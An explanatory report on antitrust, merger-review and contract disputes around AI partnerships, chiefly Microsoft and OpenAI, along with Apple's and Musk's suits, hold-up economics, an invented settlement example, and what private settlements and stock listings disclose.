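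A shareholder with more than 25 percent of the votes normally has material influence, but the CMA has also found that shareholders with smaller stakes had it. A contract can also contribute to material influence. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA used its investigations of AI partnerships to consider how supply contracts might give a partner such influence. For example, a developer that could buy computing from only one company might drop a product that its supplier disliked, even if the supplier owned no shares.

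US merger law can prohibit buying a minority stake, even one that gives the buyer no control, if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. Purchases made purely as an investment are exempt. But companies have to notify the US authorities in advance only when they buy large amounts of voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which they could buy without triggering an automatic review. That may be one reason they accepted shares without votes.

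### When an exclusive contract breaks the law

An exclusive dealing agreement commits a company to buy from, or sell through, only one partner. Most are legal. To win in a US court, a plaintiff normally has to define a market and show that the contract closes a substantial part of it to competitors. Courts rarely object if that part is below 30 to 40 percent. The defendant can reply that exclusivity made a useful investment possible, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive contract would also have made it possible.

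Suppose AI developers spend $100 billion a year on rented computing and OpenAI accounts for $25 billion of it. A contract that ties OpenAI to Azure then closes 25 percent of the market to Amazon and Google, which is probably too little to be illegal. If the court counts only developers that train frontier models, and they spend $50 billion, the same contract closes half the market. The two sides therefore often fight hardest over how to define the market.

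### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The FTC's January 2025 study covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the cloud providers had rights to shares of the developers' revenue, and that some also had consultation, exclusivity or technology rights. At least one partnership let employees work inside the partner company, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Some of the companies had also considered the possibility of the cloud provider buying the developer outright.

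Staff described two ways the partnerships could harm competition. A cloud provider that owns part of one developer might limit the computing it sells to other developers. If a contract keeps a large developer from using other cloud providers, those providers lose a customer that could have helped them grow.

The documents show that smaller developers struggled to get computing power. In 2023, one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. The documents are good evidence of a shortage, but they do not show that any provider held back chips to protect its partner.

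Staff also found that leaving a cloud provider could be slow. OpenAI had to move its services to Azure after the 2019 deal, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. A developer facing a similar delay might stay with a provider even after its contract allowed it to leave.

FTC staff did not define a market or decide whether the partnerships had harmed competition, which they said would require evidence from other companies, such as rival clouds and developers without a large backer. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in the agency's announcement, saying that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

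Two of the five commissioners supported the report only in part, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chair three days later. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. The Lexington Institute, a US think tank, argued in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* that the study had no disturbing findings. Staff accused nobody of breaking the law, but they had not tried to decide whether anyone had. The study is therefore weak support for calling the partnerships either illegal or harmless.

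### The British decisions

The CMA looked at four partnerships between large cloud providers and AI developers and concluded each time that it could not investigate the deal as a merger.

| Partnership | Decision | Why the merger rules did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI, a French developer | May 2024 | Microsoft did not have material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
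| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not acquired material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence but had not moved up to *de facto* control |

The Microsoft and OpenAI case took longest. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023 and announced its decision 15 months later (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). According to Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, the CMA considered Microsoft's investment, role in OpenAI's governance, supply of computing and rights to OpenAI's intellectual property.

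The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, as quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft's OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus*. It pointed in particular to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. It was probably referring to January 2025, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing in return for a right of first refusal.

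The CMA's test depends on a change in control, and the authority dated Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI to 2019. OpenAI had little revenue then, and the CMA did not review the deal. By the time OpenAI attracted attention, the CMA could act only if Microsoft had gained more power since. A backer that gets its influence early can therefore keep it without a merger review, as long as it stops short of control. The CMA warned that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

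The CMA's investigation of the partnership may still have weakened Microsoft's position. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while the investigation was under way, and Reuters described the move as an attempt to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The evidence that the investigation also led to the change in computing terms is weaker, because OpenAI wanted more servers than Microsoft could provide and so had its own reason to ask for the change.

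The Amazon decision is probably out of date. The CMA's turnover test then generally required a target company to have more than £70 million in annual UK sales, and the threshold has since risen to £100 million. At its third-quarter 2026 rate of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic would pass that test if about 0.2 percent of its revenue came from the UK. If Amazon made another large investment, the CMA would probably have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon could cite its lack of votes and Anthropic's many other suppliers, but the CMA could also consider Anthropic's commitment to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon.

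### OpenAI's reported threat

In June 2025, while Microsoft was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. They had considered asking federal regulators to review the contract and campaigning publicly at the same time. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI is not known to have filed a complaint. The companies responded jointly that they were still negotiating and were optimistic about continuing to work together.

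A complaint from OpenAI would have been more dangerous to Microsoft than one from an outsider. OpenAI had the contract, years of correspondence and executives who could testify about how Microsoft had used its rights. The FTC was reportedly already investigating Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses, so OpenAI would not have had to persuade it to open a case.

An investigation could have hurt Microsoft even if regulators had found nothing wrong. Investigations can take years, and the company would have had to hand over internal documents about its plans for OpenAI and for its own competing products. Customers and rivals might have used the allegations to sue for triple damages, and authorities in other countries might have opened their own cases. Microsoft knew how long this could last because it had fought the US government over Windows from 1998 to 2002.

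The accusation also threatened the contract. US courts generally do not enforce a promise if enforcing it would violate antitrust law. If Microsoft had sued OpenAI for using another cloud, OpenAI could have argued that the exclusivity clause was illegal. Microsoft would then have had to defend the clause's effect on the market as well as prove that OpenAI had broken it.

OpenAI's case had an obvious weakness, because it had signed the contract and become the leading chatbot company under it. Microsoft could have argued that a partnership that produced ChatGPT had not harmed competition. A regulator might also have investigated OpenAI's own market position. And OpenAI would have been accusing a company it still depended on for most of its computing.

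### The ChatGPT subscribers' suit

Four months later, on 13 October 2025, paying subscribers to ChatGPT Plus made a similar accusation when they sued Microsoft in federal court in San Francisco. Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025) reports that they wanted triple damages and a court order that could have forced Microsoft to sell or separate its generative AI business.

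The subscribers' theory had four steps:

1. OpenAI had promised to use only Azure for its computing.
2. As demand for ChatGPT grew, Microsoft limited how much computing OpenAI could get.
3. OpenAI could therefore serve fewer requests, which raised its prices and made its products slower and worse.
4. Microsoft promoted its own chatbot, Copilot, to the same customers.

*Antitrust Lawsuit Claims Microsoft Has Artificially Inflated ChatGPT Prices*, a ClassAction.org article, quotes the plaintiffs' claim of "massive price inflation" for tokens, the small pieces of text that OpenAI charges API users for. But the plaintiffs bought monthly subscriptions, and OpenAI had charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus since 2023, so they had to show that without Microsoft's alleged conduct the price would have fallen or the service would have been better.

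They also had to show that computing was scarce enough to keep competitors out. This became harder in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train. In their complaint, *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation*, the subscribers argued that DeepSeek had eroded this barrier to entry without eliminating it.

The companies argued in their motion to dismiss that the theory "makes no economic sense", according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025). Microsoft made money when OpenAI grew. If it received 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, it earned $4 a month from each $20 subscription. But if Copilot also cost $20, Microsoft's revenue would rise as long as more than one in five of the subscribers who left ChatGPT switched to Copilot. The real threshold would be higher, because Microsoft would also lose Azure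 sales and some of its return on OpenAI's profits, and would pay to serve the new customers. The theory is possible, but only if many subscribers switched.

A wider chip shortage could also be a simpler explanation for OpenAI's lack of computing capacity. In July 2024, Microsoft told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and Amazon said something similar that October. If every large cloud provider was short of chips, OpenAI might not have found many more elsewhere. The subscribers would have needed evidence that Microsoft withheld servers it could have given OpenAI, or that the contract stopped OpenAI from taking capacity another provider offered.

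At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft argued that any harm to ChatGPT subscribers was indirect and speculative, according to *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (Miller, 2026). The subscribers had paid OpenAI, not Microsoft, and federal antitrust law generally lets only direct buyers recover an overcharge. Microsoft asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to send the claims to arbitration if he did not dismiss them.

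In September, Pitts refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. Law360 described the suit as "trimmed", so at least one other claim apparently survives.

The arbitration ruling could matter a great deal if the subscribers revive the antitrust claim, because arbitration would probably have forced them to bring their cases one at a time. If the contract raised the price of ChatGPT Plus by $2 a month, a two-year subscriber would have lost $48, or $144 once damages are tripled, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If ten million such subscribers could sue together, Microsoft would face a claim of $1.44 billion.

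### Musk's competition claims

Musk still has competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft in California, despite losing the charity trial in May 2026. He alleges that they discouraged investors from funding rivals such as xAI. In October 2024, OpenAI reportedly asked investors in its funding round not to back several competitors. Such a request resembles exclusive dealing, with capital instead of computing as the scarce input. But xAI later raised billions of dollars, and Anthropic had raised $141 billion by 2026, so Musk would find it hard to show that OpenAI's request kept rivals from raising money.

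Musk also objects that some people had roles at both Microsoft and OpenAI. US law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing corporations. Reid Hoffman sat on both boards until March 2023, when he left OpenAI's. The usual remedy is for the director to resign from one board, which Hoffman has already done, so this claim would probably change little now. The competition claims went to mediation in July 2026, and no court has ruled on whether they are correct.

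Two of Musk's companies, X Corp and xAI (now called SpaceXAI), separately sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in 2025. Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reports that Musk's companies accused Apple of illegally shutting out rivals by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones and other Apple devices.

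Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 but kept suing OpenAI. OpenAI then demanded to see their settlement with Apple, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims. If Apple had agreed to offer Grok on iPhones, for example, OpenAI could have argued that Grok was no longer shut out. The judge ordered the parties to show him the settlement privately, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court later refused to let OpenAI see the settlement because it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI.

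A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple does not supply OpenAI's computing and is not known to own a stake in OpenAI, so a verdict would not directly affect cloud partnerships. But the jury may have to decide whether generative AI chatbots are a separate market and whether one exclusive deal can shut rivals out of it. ChatGPT subscribers would have to prove similar points about their market if they revived their claim against Microsoft.

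### Whether the partnerships created competitors

Backers can answer most of these complaints by arguing that they added competitors to the market. Without Microsoft's money and servers, OpenAI might never have built ChatGPT, and Google would have had one fewer serious rival. Anthropic could say much the same about Amazon and Google.

The FTC's documents partly support this argument. One company wrote that only a few developers could move beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing. Some developers received significantly larger discounts than cloud providers advertised. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, which it said in 2020 was among the top five publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. A provider might reasonably refuse to build such a machine if the customer could leave as soon as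 it was finished.

But the argument is a stronger defense of the investments than of exclusivity. By late 2024, Amazon and Google had together put about $10.5 billion into Anthropic, and neither had an exclusive right to supply its computing power. This suggests that a promising developer could raise billions of dollars without committing to one cloud provider. OpenAI had less choice in 2019, when it had no popular product and few investors could have judged its chances. Exclusivity was therefore easier to justify then than in January 2023, when Microsoft and OpenAI renewed it two months after ChatGPT launched.

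Help for one developer may also have disadvantaged others. When chips were scarce, start-ups without a cloud partner could not use the capacity that providers reserved for their partners. Over a longer period, a developer's promise to buy computing can help pay for new data centres, which other customers may eventually use. The FTC did not measure which effect was larger.

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI may have removed a competitor, since Microsoft had apparently agreed not to pursue AGI on its own until October 2025. Amazon and Google are not known to have made a similar promise to Anthropic.

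## Why threatened suits usually end in a new contract

In June 2025, OpenAI was reported to be planning to accuse Microsoft of breaking competition law. In March 2026, Microsoft was reported to be planning to sue over the Amazon deal. Neither plan led to a formal case, and each time the two companies announced a new agreement, about four months after the first report and 40 days after the second. Two episodes between the same companies are weak evidence of a general rule, but they are consistent with *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay. He interviewed businesspeople and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, and found that companies seldom sued partners they expected to keep trading with and often settled disputes without referring to the contract.

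### What a contract leaves open

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not cover every situation that could arise. Almost every long contract is incomplete, because nobody can foresee every product and a judge may be unable to verify facts that both parties know. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on one rule for API products and another for everything else. Four months later, OpenAI announced a product that arguably fell under both rules.

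Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that when a contract does not cover a case, the owner of the asset involved decides. They called this power residual rights of control. Suppose a printer agrees to print a newspaper every night, and the publisher then wants an extra afternoon edition that the contract does not mention. The publisher can go ahead if it owns the press, but if the printer owns it, the publisher has to ask and probably pay more. Hart and John Moore added in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) that owning an asset also gives the owner power over people who cannot work well without it.

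When all of OpenAI's products ran on Azure, OpenAI needed Microsoft's machines to launch anything. By 2026, it owned its models and could run them on Amazon's machines. So if the contract was unclear about the new product, OpenAI could launch it, and Microsoft would have had to persuade a judge to intervene.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that companies that can't foresee a product may still foresee the money it could make, and can write the contract in those terms. OpenAI's revenue share works roughly this way, since 20 percent of sales is easy to calculate whatever OpenAI sells. The April 2026 amendment relied more on such terms. Before it, somebody had to decide whether a product was an API and whether a system was AGI. The new terms depend mostly on dates and sums, although the companies could still argue about which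 products Microsoft is able to support on Azure.

### How dependence leads to hold-up

Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) why a partner's bargaining position can worsen after it signs. Before signing, a developer can choose among several cloud providers. Afterwards, its engineers adapt their software to one provider's chips, and the provider builds data centres to suit that developer. Each has then made investments that would be worth less with another partner, and each can use the other's dependence to get better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

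Suppose a provider spends $10 billion on a data centre for one developer, and other customers would pay only $6 billion to use it. Once the provider has finished building, the developer could demand a discount of almost $4 billion, and the provider would do better to agree than to look for other customers. A provider that expects this may refuse to build until the developer signs a purchase commitment. Such commitments can protect the provider from hold-up, but they also make the developer easier to hold up later.

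Hold-up is hard to prove. In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued that Fisher Body, which made car bodies, had exploited General Motors' dependence on it in the 1920s. Ronald Coase examined the records and concluded in 2000 that it had not. Outsiders have far less evidence about the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI than Coase had about Fisher Body.

### An illustrative settlement

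The figures in this example are invented. A backer threatens to sue a developer for an injunction. The backer has a 40 percent chance of winning the injunction, which would be worth $10 billion to the backer and cost the developer $30 billion. Each side would spend $1 billion on the case.

- **The backer's minimum:** 40 percent of $10 billion, less $1 billion in legal costs, is $3 billion. The backer will accept any larger payment to drop the case.
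- **The developer's maximum:** 40 percent of $30 billion, plus $1 billion in legal costs, is $13 billion. The developer will pay up to that amount to avoid the case.

Any payment from the developer to the backer between $3 billion and $13 billion leaves both better off than a trial. If they split the difference, the developer pays $8 billion. Most of this $10 billion range exists because the injunction would hurt the developer three times as much as it would help the backer. Saved legal costs account for only $2 billion of it.

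Now suppose the developer is about to sell shares, and a pending suit would cost it another $5 billion in the sale, whoever wins. It will now pay up to $18 billion to settle, and splitting the difference gives a settlement of $10.5 billion. The backer gets more even though its legal case is no stronger. To get the same increase by improving its case, it would have had to raise its chance of winning from 40 to 52.5 percent.

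The two sides may still fail to settle if they disagree about the backer's chance of winning. In the original example, a developer that thought the chance was only 5 percent would offer at most $2.5 billion, which the backer would refuse.

The example also assumes that the backer would enforce the injunction if it won. It might prefer to lift the injunction for a payment, because the developer would pay up to $30 billion and the backer would accept anything above $10 billion. If both expect to agree on $20 billion, the threatened suit is worth $7 billion to the backer and would cost the developer $9 billion. The midpoint is still $8 billion, but the range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks to $2 billion, the legal costs they would save by settling. They would then fail to settle before trial if the backer's estimate of its chances of winning was more than ten percentage points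 above the developer's estimate.

A backer that owns part of the developer has less reason to sue. If it owns 27 percent, an injunction that costs the developer $30 billion also costs the backer $8.1 billion as a shareholder, which reduces the injunction's value to the backer to $1.9 billion. A 40 percent chance of $1.9 billion is worth less than the legal costs. The developer could treat the threat as a bluff, unless the backer hoped to be paid to give up the injunction or wanted to warn its other partners.

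### How well the Microsoft and OpenAI agreements fit

In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had announced that spring that an investment of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, so Microsoft could gain from waiting. But OpenAI could threaten Microsoft with an antitrust complaint or an early declaration of AGI. The October agreement addressed both companies' main fears by letting OpenAI restructure and giving Microsoft rights that would continue after AGI.

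These facts are consistent with a hold-up by both sides but do not prove one, because a shareholder that honestly thought the restructuring undervalued its stake would also have withheld its consent.

In 2026, OpenAI again had more to lose from delay. A suit could have put Amazon's remaining $35 billion at risk and complicated the stock market listing. Microsoft and OpenAI settled one day before the launch of the product that might have broken the contract, when a deal was still better for both than a dispute over an actual breach. According to Bloomberg, they also wanted to simplify their relationship.

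The cap on OpenAI's payments doesn't fit the example as well. The developer in the example pays the backer to drop its threat, whereas OpenAI got both a limit on its payments and the freedom to use other clouds. Microsoft may have thought its case was weak, or preferred capped payments to larger ones that a declaration of AGI could stop. It may also have wanted to end exclusivity anyway, because it owned about a quarter of OpenAI and took a share of OpenAI's sales on every cloud. In that case, the companies might have signed much the same amendment without any threat.

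Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right without knowing how the contract defined an API, how each side rated its chances in court and whether the companies made promises beyond the five points they published. The model is better at explaining why Microsoft and OpenAI had reason to settle than at explaining the terms they chose.

Microsoft and OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid a partner that did only the minimum. Hart and Moore argued in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) that people who feel cheated of what a contract led them to expect will often keep to its letter and do no more. Microsoft executives complained that the Amazon deal went against the spirit of the agreement, which sounds like that kind of grievance. An aggrieved Microsoft could have delivered each batch of servers on the last permitted day, and OpenAI could have been just as slow to hand over models.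 Neither company could have sued over such delays, because the contract allowed them.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI even though the two had also been business partners since 2024, when Apple built ChatGPT into Siri, its voice assistant, and other software. On 10 July 2026, Apple accused OpenAI of using former Apple employees to steal hardware secrets. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names five defendants: two of those former employees, the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's operating company and io Products, the hardware start-up that OpenAI bought for about $6.5 billion.

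Apple alleges that one of the employees, the engineer Chang Liu, kept a work laptop when he left for OpenAI in January 2026. According to the complaint, he then used a flaw in Apple's login system to download dozens of confidential files while developing hardware for OpenAI. Apple says the other employee, Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, told job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell" sessions. It also alleges that OpenAI got one of Apple's suppliers to use a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading the supplier into thinking Apple had given permission.

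Four of the six claims rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and two on the employees' contracts. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) explains that the act allows injunctions, damages, reasonable royalties and, for wilful and malicious conduct, additional damages. Apple asked for all of these.

OpenAI denies the allegations and says it has no need for Apple's secrets. It employs more than 400 former Apple employees. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), said that hiring them was not illegal in California, but he thought OpenAI would have a problem if they had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using those documents.

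OpenAI might also argue that Apple waited too long. Dyck, a lawyer quoted in IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene* (2026), said OpenAI could accuse Apple of letting it spend two years building a hardware business before trying to bring that business down. That would resemble hold-up, because Apple would have waited until OpenAI had more to lose. Dyck considered the argument very weak, partly because each new misuse of a secret can restart the clock. Apple had also written to OpenAI about its concerns in February, and says it got no reply.

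Apple asked for a preliminary injunction in August. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to prohibit the use of Apple's information, according to *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal. But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the company would limit inspections to a small number of employees.

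The parties reached an agreement the next day, and Davila approved it on 16 October. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that the defendants agreed not to use Apple's confidential information and to preserve evidence. They had 14 days to give Apple's expert copies of employees' devices and accounts holding Apple information. The agreement made the request for an injunction unnecessary. Davila has not decided whether anyone stole a secret, and no ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit is publicly known.

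Apple and OpenAI settled part of their dispute even after Apple had sued. Once the judge had said how he would probably rule, they had little left to disagree about on that point, and settling spared OpenAI a formal order against it shortly before a planned listing. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A fall of 0.4 percent from that valuation would cost shareholders $5.6 billion, so the $5 billion loss assumed in the settlement example is plausible.

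OpenAI now has its own accusation to bargain with. On the day of the hearing, it told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, as Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. If both accusations survive, the companies could agree to drop both.

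### The arbitration over Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI is a Chinese developer best known for its Kimi models. In November 2024, the press reported that investors in Recurrent AI, an earlier company of Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin, had begun arbitration in Hong Kong against Yang and his co-founder Zhang Yutao. The investors, who included the venture capital firm GSR Ventures, claimed that the two men had started Moonshot and raised money for it before getting the waivers they needed from Recurrent AI's investors. Lawyers for the founders said the claim had no basis in law or fact. No ruling is publicly known.

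The investors and founders disagreed over who should benefit from work the founders had moved to a new company, Moonshot. While the founders still needed waivers, the investors could have asked for Moonshot shares in return. Once Moonshot had its own staff and money, the investors could no longer stop it by refusing a waiver and had to bring a claim to get anything more. By then Moonshot was worth about $3 billion, so even a small share would have been valuable.

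Alibaba, which had bought roughly 36 percent of Moonshot and also sells cloud computing, was not reported to have joined the claim. It would have had little reason to oppose the founders, since Moonshot's success would benefit it as both a shareholder and a supplier. The claimants were linked to the founders mainly through the older company.

### The suits by Microsoft's shareholders

Microsoft's shareholders cannot renegotiate its contract with OpenAI. If they dislike how Microsoft has managed the partnership, they can sell their shares, vote at the annual meeting or sue. In the summer of 2026, some of them sued in federal court in Washington state.

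A Michigan pension fund for police and firefighters filed the first case on 12 June. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Investor Sues Over AI Spending, Copilot Struggles* (2026) reports that the fund accused Microsoft of exaggerating Copilot's success and playing down concerns about its AI investments and its dealings with OpenAI. The proposed class action covers investors who bought shares between May 2025 and the day in January when Microsoft disclosed that a shortage of computing capacity was slowing Azure's growth. The Daily Record (2026) notes that such suits are common after a share price falls unexpectedly.

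According to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, the plaintiffs in the August suit allege that executives praised Microsoft's AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company was violating copyright law to train its models and falling behind other developers. To win damages for misleading statements, investors generally have to prove that executives knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. An optimistic opinion about a partnership usually doesn't meet that standard.

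Another suit, filed on 30 June, challenges Microsoft's decision to support OpenAI at all. It is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors & officers* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that Microsoft's directors breached their duties by investing in OpenAI and supplying the computing it used to train on unlicensed works. They also object to how the board persuaded shareholders in 2024 and 2025 to reject proposals about copyright risk.

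The plaintiffs can point to earlier lawsuits to show that the directors had been warned. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) dates the first copyright case of this kind against Microsoft to September 2023. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* counts three recent derivative suits over AI against executives at Microsoft and Adobe, so the theory is still new. If the plaintiffs won, a backer's directors might examine a developer's training data more closely before investing and might ask for a right to inspect it.

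### Why these disputes became formal

Shared future business seems to have been the most important factor in whether a dispute ended in a new contract. Microsoft and OpenAI could settle by trading computing, licences, revenue and access to customers. Apple and OpenAI had a smaller partnership, and Apple stated in its complaint that the ChatGPT agreement was "not at issue". A better ChatGPT contract could not have made Apple's information secret again. Musk, who sued OpenAI over its charitable purpose, was building a competitor and wanted OpenAI's leaders removed, which they were unlikely to agree to.

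Ownership can discourage or encourage a suit, depending on what the plaintiff owns. Microsoft owned part of OpenAI, so it would bear part of any damage it did to the company. Recurrent AI's investors had a reason to sue because they thought they had lost value when the founders moved to Moonshot. Microsoft's shareholders own part of the company they are suing, but the investors in the two class actions could receive damages personally while all shareholders bore the cost. Their lawyers are usually paid only if they recover money, which gives them a reason to sue that a business partner's lawyers don't have.

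The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because partners who settle quickly may leave no public trace of a dispute.

### Who is left out of a private settlement

Settling privately is faster than going to court. Musk's federal case took 21 months from filing to verdict, and the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract within two months of the Amazon deal, and no customer lost a service. If Microsoft had won an injunction, businesses could have lost agents they had already built into their work.

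The legal scholar Owen Fiss warned in *Against Settlement* (1984) that parties can settle without doing justice, and that the public then loses a ruling that might guide others. After the April amendment, it is still unclear whether a promise to keep an API on one cloud covers a product that calls a model internally. Another developer with a similar clause will have to negotiate the point again.

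When a dispute settles without a trial, the public also loses evidence. On 11 May 2026, during Musk's trial, the court disclosed planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return on its investments in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That was about seven times the $13 billion it had put into a company that a charity still controlled. The April settlement produced no comparable evidence.

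Safety terms are particularly easy to trade away in private. Suppose a contract gives a developer three months to test each new model before handing it to a backer, and the backer would pay $1 billion to remove the delay. Executives who valued the delay at less than $1 billion would accept, even if the delay protected the public from far greater harm. In the settlement example, neither side's limit includes losses to anyone else.

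In April 2026, the companies could have removed the safety guardrails on models developed after AGI without outsiders knowing, because they did not say whether the guardrails still applied. OpenAI's safety committee could have objected if it saw the draft and treated the change as a safety decision, but neither company has said whether the committee reviewed the agreement. An ordinary contract amendment probably would not trigger the 21 days' notice that the Foundation owes California.

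OpenAI's other shareholders may be left out too. Microsoft both owns part of OpenAI and supplies it, so it could gain more as a supplier from a contract that is bad for OpenAI than it would lose as an owner. Courts examine a company's deals with a controlling shareholder more strictly than its other deals. But under Delaware's 2025 rules, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes generally counts as controlling only if it can elect most of the directors. Microsoft's 27 percent would not qualify, so the other shareholders would have to rely mainly on OpenAI's board.

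A lawsuit does not always give these groups a say, either. A judge in a case between Microsoft and OpenAI would have interpreted a clause about APIs, not decided whether a model was safe, and the companies could have asked to keep the contract sealed. In class actions and derivative suits, though, a judge has to approve any settlement, and the shareholders it affects can object. Microsoft and OpenAI did not need a judge's approval for the agreement they reached in April.

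### What a stock-market listing would reveal

Microsoft has been a listed company throughout its partnership with OpenAI, yet their full contract is still secret. US rules generally require a company to file an ordinary commercial contract only if its business substantially depends on that contract. OpenAI depends on this one more than Microsoft does, so it has a much weaker argument for secrecy. When it lists its shares, it would probably have to file at least part of the agreement, and to make its confidential filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

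After listing, OpenAI would generally have four business days to report a major new agreement or amendment outside its ordinary business. It would also have to describe its dealings with anyone who owned more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, which would include Microsoft if its shares carry votes. That rule may not cover a backer with only non-voting shares, such as Amazon or Google at Anthropic, but the backer's contracts could still be important enough to disclose.

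Investors would learn less about a threatened suit than about a filed one. A listed company has to describe important lawsuits and any proceedings it knows a government is planning. But US accounting rules require it to disclose a claim that nobody has yet made only if it thinks someone will probably make the claim and there is a reasonable chance it would lose. A private warning like Microsoft's in March 2026 might therefore never appear in a filing, or appear only as a general statement that disputes with partners could harm the business.

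Disclosure also gives shareholders a new reason to sue. Microsoft publicly welcomed the Amazon deal about three weeks before the press reported that Microsoft might sue. If a listed OpenAI praised a partnership while hiding a serious threat to it, investors could claim they had been misled. OpenAI's executives would have a reason to settle even sooner, before the dispute became important enough to disclose.

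Securities rules protect investors, so a company decides what to disclose based on what would matter to someone buying its shares. The size of a purchase commitment would clearly matter, but OpenAI could redact the details of a safety test that it judged financially unimportant. California's attorney general is more likely to learn about such terms, because the state can question OpenAI's senior managers at regular meetings.
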